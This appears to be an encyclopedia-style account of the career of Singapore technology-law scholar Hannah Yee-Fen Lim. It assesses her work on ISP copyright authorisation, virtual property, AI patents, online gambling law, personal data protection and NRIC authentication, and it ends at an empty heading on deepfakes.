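# Hannah Yee-Fen Lim: career and work in technology law

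## Career: from computer science in Sydney to business law in Singapore

Hannah Yee-Fen Lim is an associate professor of business law at Nanyang Business School, Nanyang Technological University (NTU), in Singapore. She works on technology law, studying how rules written for older things apply to software, networks and data. Over three decades she has written on internet copyright, virtual property, data protection, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence. She trained in computer science before law, and has advised government ministries and international bodies. Her earlier work appears under the name Yee Fen Lim, and some later work under Hannah Lim Yee Fen.

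Most of the public record of this career comes from Lim herself. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (Lim, 2025), dated 12 May, lists her posts, grants and appointments over 38 pages. Shorter biographies include Galexia's *Yee Fen (Hannah) Lim* and *Hannah YeeFen Lim* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They agree with the CV on the main facts, but they are weak independent confirmation because they share whole phrases and so probably go back to one text.

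### Education and posts

Lim took a science degree at the University of Sydney in 1991, majoring in computer science. Her final-year project applied AI to public transportation using Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and logical rules and the computer derives answers from them. Her supervisor was Ross Quinlan, best known for algorithms that learn decision trees from data. Prolog belongs to an older style of AI, in which a person can trace each conclusion back to the rule that produced it. This is not possible with the artificial neural networks she discusses in her recent patent-law articles.

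She earned a law degree from the same university in 1993 and a research master's in 1998. Her thesis dealt with whether "content carriers", companies that merely transmit other people's material, should be liable for those people's copyright infringement. A research fund of Telstra, the Australian telephone company and itself a carrier, paid her scholarship in 1995 and 1996. She published her first article on the subject in 1994 and was still writing about it in 2011.

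Her early jobs combined computing and law. In 1993 and 1994 she managed the computer systems of Sydney's law library and worked part-time as a software engineer under Alan Tyree, a professor in the law faculty. She also ran seminars for lawyers on legal databases and, from March 1994, on the internet.

After two years as an adjunct at Sydney, she joined the University of New South Wales in 1997, first in its law school and then in its school of business law and taxation. She moved to Macquarie University, also in Sydney, in July 1999 and stayed until August 2006, rising from lecturer to associate professor. From 2001 she also consulted for Galexia, a firm that advises on privacy, electronic identity and technology law, and she worked there full-time for a year from August 2006. Lim gives 2011 as the end of the consultancy, but the firm's page, which mentions a book she published in 2017,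 still describes her as a principal consultant.

She came to Singapore in August 2007 as a full-time visiting professor at the National University of Singapore's law faculty. In June 2011 she took up her present post, with tenure, at Nanyang Business School, and she qualified as an advocate and solicitor, Singapore's title for an admitted lawyer, the same year. Her CV of May 2025 is the latest dated record of the post, and no later source shows a change. She also made shorter research visits to Harvard in 2010, Cambridge in 2013 and King's College London in 2024.

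### Teaching and books

Business schools employ lawyers because business graduates will sign contracts, hold customer data and sit on boards without being lawyers. Business law scholars teach students who need to recognise legal problems early, and their research tends to address questions a firm would ask, such as who pays if a product fails, who owns the data and what a regulator will want to see. Lim has taught the general business law course at NTU since 2011. She has also designed courses on technology, including a postgraduate course on ethics and governance in technology management, which she taught from 2018 to 2023, and an undergraduate course on AI law "from Financial Services to Autonomous Vehicles", which ran from 2021 to 2023. Since 2024 she has taught a postgraduate course she designed on the ethics and law of blockchain, a type of ledger that many computers share and that underlies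 cryptocurrencies.

Her books also moved from general surveys of internet law to single technologies. Galexia's publication list, *Professor Yee Fen (Hannah) LIM*, includes her books up to 2017, and her CV adds the last one.

| Book | Editions | Publisher | Written with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyberspace Law: Commentaries and Materials* | 2002 (569 pages), 2007 (752 pages) | Oxford University Press | Sole author |
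| *Internet and E-Commerce Law: Technology, Law and Policy* | 2007, 2011 (1,286 pages) | Thomson | A. Fitzgerald, B. Fitzgerald and Middleton, with Beale (2007) or Clark (2011) |
| *Data Protection in the Practical Context: Strategies and Techniques* | 2017 (400 pages) | Academy Publishing | Sole author |
| *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law: Technology, Algorithms, and Ethics* | 2018 (200 pages) | Edward Elgar | Sole author |

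That makes four titles, although Coursalytics' *Hannah Lim*, a copy of an older NTU biography, gives six books because it counts each edition. William Gummow, then a judge of the High Court of Australia, wrote the foreword to the second edition of *Cyberspace Law*. Her CV numbers 48 journal papers, but two of the entries describe expert appointments, which leaves 46, one of them still forthcoming in May 2025. Most are legal analysis that she wrote alone. Several of the more recent ones are surveys co-written with hospital researchers, including a group of papers on how people in Singapore responded to digital contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic.

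### Research money

Lim's biography on Coursalytics lists her as principal investigator or co-investigator on grants of more than S$58 million (Singapore dollars). Of that, S$56 million funds the whole of DESCARTES from 2022 to 2026, a joint programme of French and Singaporean research bodies on AI for decisions in critical urban systems. Lim is a co-investigator on one part of it, the work package on law, ethics and AI, and she does not state that package's share of the money.

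Lim leads two grants from Singapore's National Research Foundation, which total about S$1.09 million. One provides S$600,000 to study why operators of critical infrastructure are slow to adopt new cybersecurity tools, and the other provides S$488,508 for work on governing health data. She is also a co-investigator on ATTAIN\*SG, a project of just under S$500,000 on public trust in self-driving vehicles. These are large sums for a legal academic. Her Australian university grants between 1998 and 2006 ranged from A$3,000 to about A$19,000. In those years she also worked on an Australian aid project of more than A$2 million, shared with Galexia, to harmonise electronic commerce law across South-East Asia.

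### In the media

Lim comments often in the press and on air, mostly in Singapore. Her CV lists 79 media items between 2003 and January 2025, beginning with a television interview on spam and ending with radio interviews on scams and identity numbers. Others cover gold farming in online games, Bitcoin, the restructuring of a newspaper group, Tesla's robotaxi and whether taking a supermarket plastic bag without paying is theft. The outlets include the broadcaster CNA, *The Straits Times*, Reuters and the BBC, and she has given at least one live interview in Mandarin. The list is good evidence that journalists find her useful for explaining law quickly, but it has little bearing on whether lawyers accept her arguments.

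### Kinds of advisory work

Some of her advisory roles are better evidence of her influence than others. She has served on expert panels or working groups for several bodies that reform the law on digital assets and for the United Nations' trade law commission. In these roles she discusses a problem with other specialists over months or years, and the final document usually carries her name. Membership is easy to verify and shows that the body wanted her expertise, but it does not show which passages she shaped or whether the group overruled her.

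Lim was an external reviewer of the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health before its publication in 2021. An external reviewer has less influence over a text than its drafters, who have already settled the structure and can ignore the reviewer's comments.

Lim's confidential advice to government is the hardest part of her work to assess. She reports advising Singapore's intellectual property office (2008–2010), its media regulator (2010–2011), the Ministry of Home Affairs and, since 2013, the Ministry of Law, which consulted her privately on copyright reform and more recently on online safety. This could be her most influential role, since officials may act directly on what an adviser writes. But outsiders have only her word for what the advice contained, and can at most compare the resulting law with what she argued in public.

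She has also done paid consultancy, including reviewing legislation for Vanuatu, Samoa and Niue between 2007 and 2009. In 2011 and 2012 she and Galexia colleagues wrote a scorecard of national cloud computing policies. The Business Software Alliance, a software industry group, commissioned the scorecard, so it may reflect the industry's interests.

### A worked example: online gambling

Online gambling is the best area in which to test a claim that Lim influenced the law, because the reports, debates and statutes are all public. In July 2010 the Law Reform Committee of the Singapore Academy of Law, the professional body for the country's lawyers, published a report on online gaming that Lim wrote with four other members of a sub-committee. According to the Singapore Academy of Law's *About the project*, the committee found the law ambiguous because it had not kept up with technology, and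 asked for clarity about which kinds of online gambling and related activity legislation should cover. It also asked legislators to consider criminal penalties for operators, internet providers, individual gamblers, advertisers and payment firms, and to consider applying the law to people outside Singapore. The committee left these questions mostly to Parliament and did not propose a particular ban.

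Lim then advised the Ministry of Home Affairs, from 2012 to either 2013 or 2014, as two entries in her CV give different end dates. She writes that this advice "resulted in new legislation being enacted", while according to the Coursalytics biography, the law reform work "led to" the same Act. In November 2013 the government announced its plans at a symposium where she spoke.

The Ministry of Home Affairs also sought advice from the public, inviting comments for six weeks, until 10 January 2014, in its *Public Consultation on Proposed Framework to Restrict Remote Gambling* (2013). Parliament passed the Remote Gambling Act on 7 October 2014, and it took effect on 2 February 2015. The Act made unauthorised remote gambling a crime for everyone involved, including operators, agents and individual gamblers. It also let the authorities block websites and payments, and allowed for exempt operators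 under strict conditions. GGRAsia (2014), a gambling news service, reported that the ban in the Bill would apply wherever the operator was, as long as part of the gambling took place in Singapore.

The Act settled nearly every question on the committee's list, usually by taking the stricter option. This is consistent with the committee having influenced it, though any government legislating on online gambling would have faced the same questions. The parliamentary record better supports a more modest claim, that the report helped to put the subject on the agenda and gave legislators a reference point. Two members of parliament referred to it, one in 2012 and the other in the 2014 debate itself. The latter, Singh (2014), in *Debate on Remote Gambling Bill*, recalled the committee's observation that recent events suggested "a more open state policy" towards controlled gambling, although Parliament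 was by then voting for a general ban with exceptions. It is impossible to tell from outside whether Lim's confidential advice had any further effect.

The Remote Gambling Act lasted less than eight years. In April 2020 the government announced a single regulator for all gambling, and in July 2021 it consulted on new legislation. Chambers' *Gaming Law 2022* (2022), a guide for practitioners, cites easier access to online gambling and the blurring line between gambling and gaming as reasons. The second is close to the ambiguity the committee had pointed out in 2010. Parliament passed the *Gambling Control Act 2022* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2022) on 11 March 2022. Most of it took effect that August, and it replaced the Remote Gambling Act and older betting and gaming laws.

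### Common law, negligence and what a citation means

Lim could use her Australian training in Singapore because both countries follow the common law, a tradition shared with England in which courts build on earlier judgments. Courts must follow rulings from higher courts in their own country and may follow foreign rulings they find persuasive, so a Singapore lawyer has good reason to read Australian cases. Parliament can override judge-made law with a statute, as it did for gambling, and the courts then interpret the statute case by case.

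Negligence, a part of the common law that matters a great deal for new technology, is civil liability for harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires. The person suing has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this failure caused the harm. The standard is normally objective. The judge asks what a reasonable person would have done in the defendant's position, so a learner driver who does her best and still hits a cyclist can be liable. The judge compares a surgeon or an engineer with a competent member of the profession. When a machine is new, there may be no settled practice to compare with and no similar earlier case, so judges have to reason by analogy.

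Academic writing can influence a court but never binds it. A judge may cite an article merely to show that a debate exists, or as one of several supports for a point already decided on other grounds. A judge who adopts a scholar's reasoning goes further and rests the result on it. One rough test is whether the decision would still stand without the citation and its argument. A judge can also cite a text in order to set it aside. In *Peh Hai Yam v Public Prosecutor*, an appeal to the High Court of Singapore against nine convictions under the Betting Act, See (2017) referred to the 2010 gambling report in two paragraphs but distinguished it, finding that its statements did not fit the facts of the case. Someone counting citations would still record this as a success. Lim claims far more for her copyright research, which she says "formed the reason for decision" in the High Court of Australia's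 2012 iiNet case. Galexia calls it "one of the key reasons". Only reading the judgment can show which account is right, if either is.

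## Copyright liability, virtual property and AI inventions

Lim's *Cyberspace Law* is a book of "commentaries and materials", a format that combines extracts from judgments and statutes with the author's explanations. According to Galexia's list, the second edition has chapters on data protection and authentication (proving that someone is who they claim to be). William Gummow's foreword to that edition is a compliment rather than a review, but it suggests that he knew Lim's work by 2007. Five years later he was one of the judges who decided iiNet.

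Her articles have a narrower aim than the book. Each takes an established legal category and asks whether something digital fits into it.

### Does an internet provider authorise its customers' piracy?

Someone who copies a film without permission infringes copyright directly. A second person who sanctioned or permitted the copying can also be liable, for authorising it. Authorisation claims appeal to copyright owners because suing one company is cheaper than suing thousands of its customers. Courts have long struggled to decide how little a defendant can do and still "authorise" an infringement.

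In *Roadshow Films Pty Ltd v iiNet Limited* (2012), the judges of the High Court of Australia traced the problem to a 1924 English case, *Evans v Hulton*, in which the judge used a dictionary definition of "authorise" as "sanction, approve or countenance". "Countenance" is the loosest of the three, since a person can arguably countenance something by doing nothing. A later English judge, Lord Justice Atkin, preferred a stricter test, under which the defendant must grant, or claim to grant, the right to do the act. The House of Lords applied his test in *Amstrad* (1988), which concerned hi-fi systems that could copy tapes. The sellers had enabled buyers to copy tapes but had not claimed to give them the right to do so.

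Australian law was more generous to copyright owners. In *Moorhouse* (1975) the High Court held a university liable because a library user had copied a book on its photocopier. Justice Gibbs reasoned that a person authorises infringement if they control the means of infringing, supply it with reason to suspect misuse, and fail to take reasonable steps to limit it. In 2000 the Australian Parliament enacted part of this reasoning, requiring courts to consider the defendant's power to prevent the infringement, their relationship with the infringer, and whether they took reasonable steps.

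Lim applied the doctrine of authorisation to multimedia in 1994 and to internet providers in 1997. In a 2011 article, "'Bound to Infringe': The Forgotten Child of the Doctrine of Authorisation of Copyright Infringement", she went back to *Evans*. The court in that case held that a man who sold a manuscript for publication without owning the copyright had authorised its publication, even though he did not control the steps the buyer took to publish it. Lord Templeman later explained in *Amstrad* that the object of such a sale was "bound to infringe", the phrase in Lim's title. If *Evans* is right, a defendant can authorise an infringement without controlling it, at least where the transaction can only lead to infringement.

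This weakens an internet provider's defence that it could not control its customers. But it also suggests a different defence, because internet access has many lawful uses and so does not inevitably lead to infringement.

iiNet was Australia's third-largest internet provider, with about 490,000 customers. Some of them shared films through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also upload pieces of it to others. From July 2008 an industry body, the Australian Federation Against Copyright Theft, sent iiNet weekly notices listing internet addresses that its investigators had linked to pirated films. iiNet's contracts banned illegal use and allowed it to disconnect offenders, but it took no action on the notices. It replied that an internet address does not identify a person, because the connection might belong to a school, a library or a café. Thirty-four film and television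 companies sued. They lost at trial, lost again by two judges to one on appeal, and in April 2012 lost unanimously in the High Court.

In the main judgment, Chief Justice French and Justices Crennan and Kiefel found that iiNet had no part in BitTorrent, did not host the films and could not remove or block them. Its only power was indirect. It could end a customer's contract, but the customer could then sign up with a competitor. The judges also thought it reasonable for iiNet not to act on the notices, because they did not explain how the investigators had gathered their data, and iiNet could face a claim if it disconnected someone wrongly. iiNet learned the investigators' method only from expert reports in the lawsuit.

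Justices Gummow and Hayne agreed with the result but wrote separately. They compared the film companies' case to a negligence claim, because it would oblige iiNet to protect copyright owners from other people's wrongs, and the common law rarely makes anyone liable for merely failing to act. They wrote that it was "too long a march" from iiNet's indifference to "countenancing" and then to authorisation.

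The judgment cites Lim once, in footnote 139 to paragraph 121 of Gummow and Hayne's reasons. The footnote refers to three pages of "Bound to Infringe" to support the point that the seller in *Evans* authorised the publication even though he did not "control" the steps towards it. In paragraph 146, the two judges returned to the idea and found that iiNet's business did not make infringement "bound" to happen.

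Lim's influence on the decision was much smaller than she claims when she writes that the court followed her research and that it "formed the reason for decision". The three judges who gave the main reasons did not cite her. They also held that an authoriser "must have a power to prevent the primary infringements", which is hard to reconcile with liability for a seller who controlled nothing. Gummow and Hayne relied on the "bound" point, but also on the incomplete notices and the harm of cutting off lawful uses, and their conclusion would stand without it. Galexia's description, "one of the key reasons", is also too strong. The citation does show that two judges of Australia's highest court accepted her reading of an old case and then checked whether iiNet fell within it.

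IPwars' *Roadshow v iiNet* (2012), a comment on a legal blog, suggested on a first look that the decision might move Australian law back towards the narrower British and Canadian approach. The main judgment also acknowledged that authorisation was "not readily suited" to stopping file-sharing on this scale, and pointed to special legislation in other countries, including schemes that split enforcement costs between providers and copyright owners.

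### Can virtual land be property?

Second Life is a three-dimensional online world with no levels to complete, run by the American company Linden Research. Users build things and trade them in a currency they can exchange for US dollars, and since December 2003 they have been able to buy land. One user, Ailin Graef, started with a US$9.95 account and reportedly became a millionaire, largely by developing, renting out and reselling virtual real estate.

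Marc Bragg, a Pennsylvania lawyer, also invested in this land. He learned how to reach auctions at unlisted web addresses, where few others could bid, and bought a parcel called Taessot for US$300.01, although Linden's minimum was normally US$1,000. Linden froze his account, resold everything he owned there and paid him nothing. Bragg sued, and in 2007 a federal court refused to enforce the arbitration clause in Linden's contract because the terms were unconscionably one-sided. The parties settled that October, before any court decided whether Bragg had owned property.

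Lim (2010), in *Virtual World, Virtual Land but Real Property*, argues that the powers Second Life gives a landowner amount to a property right, and that its closest relative is a lease. She draws on decisions of the High Court of Australia and the writings of the property scholar Kevin Gray, which treat property as a legally recognised power over a thing, not the thing itself. Its two main features are a presumptive right to exclude others and a discretion over how to use the asset. A Second Life landowner can close the land to the general public or admit only a certain group or up to 50 particular avatars (the figures that represent users). The owner can also sell timed entry passes, reshape the ground, divide the parcel, and sell it or give it away.

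Linden argued in the lawsuit that buyers held only a contractual licence and had paid for access to servers, storage and bandwidth, which together produced an "experience" of land. Lim accepts that this is probably scientifically accurate, but replies that the law does not always adopt the scientific view. She also argues that people do not spend thousands of dollars on an experience of land, and that Linden had led them to expect ownership. Its chief executive, Philip Rosedale, said in a 2005 interview that "we sold the title".

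Rosedale's statements are damaging, but they better support a claim that Linden misled its customers than a claim that the customers owned property. A company cannot create a new type of property right by advertising one. de Zwart (2010), in *Contractual Communities*, describes a class action that other users filed that April, alleging among other things that Linden had misled people into investing in the belief that they would own their virtual land outright.

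The contract is a further difficulty for Lim because it let Linden close any account "for any reason or no reason" and without a refund. She compares this with public housing in Singapore. The Housing and Development Board usually sells flats on 99-year leases, and buyers have property rights even though the Board can take a flat back early in certain circumstances, such as when the owner leaves rent unpaid for three months after a demand. Lim admits that Linden, unlike the Board, could act on a whim and without compensation. In her view, this shows that Linden's terms are unfair but does not affect whether the land is property.

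The Australian case *R v Toohey* (1982) is less helpful to Lim. The High Court held that licences to graze livestock on public land were not interests in land, partly because a minister could cancel them on three months' notice. Lim replies that the judges also relied on the fact that holders could not transfer the licences and needed permission to build, and that Second Life has neither restriction. She adds that the judges were interpreting a particular statute, and she adopts Gray's objection that it is circular to require "permanence" before calling something property, since a right often becomes permanent only because a court calls it property.

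Her best authority is another Australian case, *Unimin v Commonwealth* (1974). A company had a contractual right to remove sand from someone else's land, and either side could end the arrangement on a month's notice. The court still found that the company had an interest in the land.

*Unimin* is a good answer to the narrow argument that a right cannot be property if someone can end it at will. But the sand company held a kind of right over land that the common law already recognised, whereas Lim needs a court to accept a new one. The right to exclude is also a problem. A tenant can normally keep out the landlord as well as strangers until the lease ends, but a landowner in Second Life relies on Linden's software to exclude other users and has no comparable way to exclude Linden. Tang writes in *Legal Realities of Virtual Property* that Australian common law has yet to recognise virtual property.

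Lim also considers what would follow if she were right, and her proposals are modest. Linden has to protect the wider community, so she does not think it should have to keep a rule-breaker in Second Life. But a banned user should have a reasonable time to sell the land, which Linden might hold on trust in the meantime, and Linden should accept the buyer as the new owner. If Linden bans someone who has broken no rule, Lim suggests that the user's best course may be to challenge the termination clause as unconscionable. The user would then be relying on contract law, whose remedies she had called a "failure" in the subtitle of a 2009 article, "Who Monitors the Monitor?". She has no firm answer for what happens if Linden goes out of business and its servers stay off, but writes that users may simply have to accept that risk.

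### From email accounts to digital assets

In 2011 Lim asked the same question about email in the article "Is an Email Account 'Property'?". The licence objection applies here too, because the provider runs the servers and sets the terms. According to her CV, a New Zealand court cited this research with approval and relied on it in *Salih v Cho* in 2018.

However, the CV cites *Salih v Cho* as an "Expert Determination", which is not a court judgment. New Zealand's Domain Name Commission uses the term for an independent expert's ruling in a dispute over a .nz domain name. The expert's authority comes from the contract people accept when they register a name, and the complainant has to show that they have rights and that the registration is unfair. *Salih v Cho* may have come from this scheme. Either way, an expert determination does not bind later courts, so it is weak evidence that New Zealand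 law treats an email account as property.

Crypto-tokens made the question more urgent. English law traditionally divided personal property into physical things and legal claims, such as debts, and a token is neither. Several bodies took up the problem, and Lim had a part in the work of at least three. According to her CV, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends changes to the law, repeatedly cited her articles with approval in its 549-page consultation paper of 2022. She does not report that any other body involved in this reform work used her published arguments.

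Her name appears in the other documents because she took part in the work. The Law Commission's final report of 2023 lists her as a consultee and a member of its advisory panel. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that works to harmonise private law, credits her in its 2023 principles on digital assets as a member of the 15-person working group. She presented her own proposed definition of "digital assets" at a meeting in November 2021, although the principles are the work of the whole group. In October 2023 she advised a joint project of UNIDROIT and the Hague Conference, which harmonises the rules on which country's law governs a cross-border dispute. She calls her role "instrumental in shaping" an international legal instrument, but the evidence she gives is an invitation to the project's second meeting.

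The UK Parliament passed the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act in December 2025. Under the Act, something can be property even if it is neither a physical thing nor a legal claim, and the courts decide what qualifies. This supports Lim's general position that property can take new and intangible forms, but it gives less support for treating virtual land as property. Someone who holds the private key to a bitcoin, the secret code needed to transfer it, can prevent anyone else from spending the bitcoin, and no company can cancel it under its terms of service. Land in Second Life, by contrast, exists only while Linden runs the servers, so the licence objection still applies.

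### Is a neural network a computer program?

UK patent law does not protect a computer program "as such". This rule is hard to apply to artificial neural networks because nobody writes out the steps a network uses to turn an input into an answer. Engineers instead write a training procedure, which adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers are good enough.

The leading case concerns Emotional Perception AI, a company that applied to patent a network that recommends music listeners would feel is similar. In 2023 the High Court in London held that the exclusion for computer programs did not apply. The Court of Appeal reversed this in 2024, reasoning that the network is a program because its weights are instructions to a machine. In February 2026 the UK Supreme Court agreed that the network is a program, but held that a claim involving hardware is not a claim to a program "as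 such". It sent the application back to the patent office for further examination.

Lim wrote two articles for the *European Intellectual Property Review* before that ruling. "AI and Computer Programs in UK Patent Law: A Messy Mix" appeared in 2025, and "Complexities of AI and Artificial Neural Networks in Patent Law Decisions" was forthcoming that May. The case law was messy, and three courts went on to give three different answers. The Supreme Court's approach makes it less important whether a neural network is a program. If ordinary hardware is enough to avoid the exclusion, an applicant gains little by proving that it is not, and the harder task is to show that the invention is new and not obvious.

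## Personal data, identity numbers and deepfakes

Lim's work on personal data concerns Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act 2012 (PDPA). She lectured on the proposed law at the Singapore Academy of Law in May 2012, five months before Parliament debated the Bill.

The PDPA governs how private organisations collect, use and disclose personal data. They normally need a person's consent, must say what they want the data for, and may use it only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. They must also keep the data reasonably secure and let people see and correct it. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) enforces the Act and can order an organisation to stop using data, destroy it or pay a penalty. Government agencies are exempt and follow their own internal rules.

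### The 2017 book

Lim's *Data Protection in the Practical Context* (May 2017) explains the Act's duties one by one to lawyers and businesses. It also covers the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, because that law applies to many companies outside Europe. Lim's main practical argument is that a firm can comply in a way that adds value to the business. That September, she made a similar case in a newspaper article, which her university republished as *The costs of not protecting personal data* (2017). She wrote that firms should treat data protection like the cost of protecting any other asset. But she saw a chicken-and-egg problem, since firms have little reason to take care while people hand over their identity numbers to enter a lucky draw.

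Lim used the case of Erin Andrews, an American sportscaster, as a warning. Staff at a Nashville hotel confirmed to a stalker that she was a guest, and a hotel phone displayed her room number when he called her. He took the room next door, removed her peephole, filmed her naked and put the video online. A court awarded her US$55 million. Lim thinks both disclosures would have breached the PDPA had they happened in Singapore. The case shows how much harm a trivial-looking disclosure can do, although Andrews sued for negligence and had no equivalent of the PDPA to rely on.

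The book also criticised the PDPA for not protecting NRIC numbers, the unique numbers on Singapore identity cards. Lim recalls this criticism in *NRIC debacle boils down to the legal difference between identification and authentication*, a December 2024 commentary. It is best read as a call for extra protection, because the Act already covered NRIC numbers as ordinary personal data. The PDPC treats even part of an NRIC number as personal data, according to *Authentication versus identification and the use of the Singapore NRIC number*, by the law firm Kennedys.

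Lim worried mainly about identity theft and about outsiders using NRIC numbers to link records. For example, someone with access to both a hospital's and a bank's records could work out that the woman who visited the hospital yesterday is the same one who went to the bank today. In August 2018 the PDPC issued guidelines that treated the use and disclosure of NRIC numbers as a special concern and introduced masking, which hides all but the last few characters. Lim points out that the guidelines' arguments resemble hers, but this is weak evidence of influence, since any regulator could see the risks of a permanent number that so many businesses ask for.

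### Is data protection law enough?

In 2015, two years before the book, Lim's article "The Data Protection Paradigm for the Tort of Privacy", in the Singapore Academy of Law Journal, favoured data protection law over a new tort of privacy in Singapore. Such a tort would let victims sue for invasions of privacy. Relying on data protection law has practical advantages, since the PDPA imposes duties before anything goes wrong and a regulator can investigate at no cost to the victim.

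Other Singapore lawyers have since taken the opposite view. The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on Civil Liability for Misuse of Private Information* (2020) describes the existing remedies as a patchwork, made up partly of laws designed for other problems, and recommends a new statutory tort. Saw, Chan and Chai (2020), in *Revisiting the law of confidence in Singapore*, want the courts, rather than Parliament, to create the tort. They argue that the action for breach of confidence confuses privacy with commercial secrecy and protects privacy poorly.

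The disagreement depends partly on what a victim can get from a court under the PDPA itself. The Act lets people sue if a breach directly causes them "loss or damage", but it does not define that phrase. This right was in section 32 and is now in section 48O (Global Compliance News, 2022). If the phrase covered only financial loss and physical or psychiatric injury, few victims could use the right.

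The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Reed, Michael v Bellingham, Alex* (2022). Alex Bellingham had helped manage a fund that invested in student property in Edinburgh. He left for a competitor in 2017, and in August 2018 he emailed Michael Reed, an investor in the fund, to offer new investments for his "upcoming Edinburgh exit". Reed asked how Bellingham had got his details and how he would protect them. Bellingham replied that Reed's email address was on LinkedIn and promised not to contact him again, but he would not undertake to stop using the data.

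Bellingham's former employers sued first, and Reed joined the case as a plaintiff in May 2019. The District Court rejected the employers' claim because the data was not theirs, but granted Reed an injunction. The High Court overturned the injunction, holding that neither distress nor loss of control over data was "loss or damage". The Court of Appeal restored it in September 2022.

The appeal judges agreed with the High Court that loss of control over personal data is not "loss or damage". Every breach of the relevant parts of the Act involves some loss of control, so counting it would make the requirement meaningless. Unlike the High Court, they held that emotional distress does count. Parliament had created this right to sue, so its scope depended on the purpose of the Act rather than the kinds of harm the common law usually recognises. Distress is often the only harm a data breach causes,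 and the judges reasoned that excluding it would leave victims with a right they could seldom use. To keep out frivolous claims, they relied on the need for a direct causal link and the principle that trivial annoyance does not count.

The court was generous to Reed in finding that he had suffered distress. His emails were calm, and in one he said he would be "delighted" to discuss the investments. In his sworn evidence, he said only that he was "very surprised" and found the use of his data unacceptable. The judges inferred distress mainly from Bellingham's refusal to give an undertaking, and also from the sensitivity of financial data and the steps Reed took to protect himself.

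*Reed* strengthens Lim's 2015 position because data protection law now compensates a harm that people usually associate with privacy. But someone who has lost control of their data without suffering real distress still cannot sue, and the PDPA gives no claim against a government agency. The tort proposed by the Singapore Academy of Law would bind the Government but cover only intentional disclosure or misuse.

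Lim writes that the court cited her book "with approval" and relied on it. The judgment cites it once, in paragraph 39, on a side issue. Bellingham had argued that the duty to obtain consent applies only to companies, because one exception to it, for "business asset transactions" such as mergers, is meant for companies. The court cited paragraph 5.102 of Lim's book to explain that this exception allows data about people such as employees and shareholders to be disclosed to a prospective buyer without their consent. Lim knew this part of the Act well and had given a talk on it in 2016. But the court rejected Bellingham's argument because the Act defines "organisation" to include individuals, and because an exception for companies would not show that the duty applies only to them. Neither reason depends on her book, and the court did not cite it on distress or loss of control.

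### The NRIC dispute

On 9 December 2024 Singapore's company regulator, ACRA, launched a new version of its Bizfile portal. Anyone could search it by name and see a person's full NRIC number for free. After a public outcry, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information said on 14 December that NRIC numbers were no more sensitive than names. It had been planning to end the masking of NRIC numbers, but ACRA had acted too early. A review panel later found that ACRA had misread an internal directive from the ministry.

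The ministry's technical argument against masking was sound. A masked number typically shows the last three digits and the final letter, such as 567A. For citizens and permanent residents born since 1968, the first two of the seven digits give the year of birth, so anyone who knows a person's age has only two digits left to guess, or 100 possibilities. The final letter is a checksum with 11 possible values, so only about nine of those possibilities fit.

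Lim explained the dispute with the example of two women named Mary, one aged 50 and the other 20. An NRIC number can identify which Mary someone means. When one of them logs in to a bank account, the bank has to authenticate her, which means confirming that she is the Mary she claims to be and may use the account. A number can identify someone even if everybody knows it, but it can authenticate them only if it is secret, and Lim argues that NRIC numbers stopped being secret long ago. Estate agents collect them to check tenants' immigration status, often with a photo of the card, and telephone companies hold them too.

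She therefore attributes the harm to organisations that accept the number as proof of identity, a practice she blames on their "sloppy attitudes". Once they stop, a thief gains little from knowing the number, and masking can end.

This greatly qualifies what she argued in 2017. Lim now thinks NRIC numbers need protection only while organisations use them to authenticate people. Her new position is convincing on identity theft but weaker on linking records. She answers her old concern by pointing out that phone numbers, home addresses and credit card details now link people's records as well. But people can change a phone number or a card, whereas an NRIC number normally stays the same for life. Mary will still be easy to trace if a hospital and a bank both record her number, even if neither uses it as a password.

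Singapore's policy has followed the same distinction. On 26 June 2025 the PDPC and the Cyber Security Agency advised private organisations to stop authenticating people with full or partial NRIC numbers "as soon as possible". Banks and insurers had commonly used these numbers in passwords for emailed statements, often with a date of birth. Pillai and Soh (2025), in *Experts welcome advisory against private-sector use of NRIC numbers for authentication*, reported that banks were exploring alternatives, while the telephone company Singtel wanted to see new guidelines before assessing the effect on its business.

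The government later gave private organisations until 31 December 2026 to stop using NRIC numbers for authentication, and the PDPC will step up enforcement from 1 January 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore moves to end use of NRIC numbers for authentication*. Government agencies have already stopped. The PDPC is relying on the Act's existing duty to make reasonable security arrangements, which an organisation may have breached if it lets people access personal data with an NRIC number. These measures fit Lim's diagnosis, but the distinction is standard in computer security, and the ministry was already planning to teach it to the public before her commentary appeared.

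### Public keys and face photos

Lim's forecast was less successful. She expected Singapore to move fully to public key infrastructure (PKI) in 2025, "possibly even using the NRIC number as the public key". She thought this explained why the government was so relaxed about disclosure.

In public key cryptography, each user has two mathematically linked keys. The private key stays secret, ideally on the user's own device, while anyone may see the public key. To log a customer in, a bank can send a fresh challenge, which the customer's device signs with the private key. The bank then checks the signature with the public key and never learns the private one. Public key infrastructure (PKI) adds certificates, in which a trusted body vouches that a particular public key belongs to a particular person.

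An NRIC number cannot be a public key in a system of this kind. The government assigns it, so it has no mathematical link to a private key. It is also too short, with only seven digits, whereas a typical public key in RSA, a widely used method, has more than 600. The certificate could include the NRIC number to show whose key it is. Lim does not mention identity-based cryptography, a less common technique that does allow an ordinary identifier to act as a public key. Its main drawback is that a central authority must compute everyone's private key and could therefore impersonate anyone.

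She also says Singapore chose two-factor authentication instead of PKI. The two are compatible, since a private key on a phone or smart card can be one of the factors. The 2025 advisory let organisations choose a method to suit the risk and did not require PKI. The options Kennedys lists include complex passwords, security tokens and biometrics such as a fingerprint or face.

The last of these conflicts with Lim's claim that a photo of a face is "useless for authentication". She is right that sending someone a photo doesn't prove who you are, because anyone can copy it. But Singpass, Singapore's national digital identity service, has offered face verification since 2020. The user's camera captures a live image, and the system compares it with a photo in government records and checks that a real person is present. An official can do much the same by comparing a visitor with the photo on their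 identity card. Lim also calls thumbprints "perverse tools" for identification, yet police use fingerprints to identify unknown suspects. Organisations can use both faces and fingerprints for either identification or authentication.

### Deepfakes and online safety law

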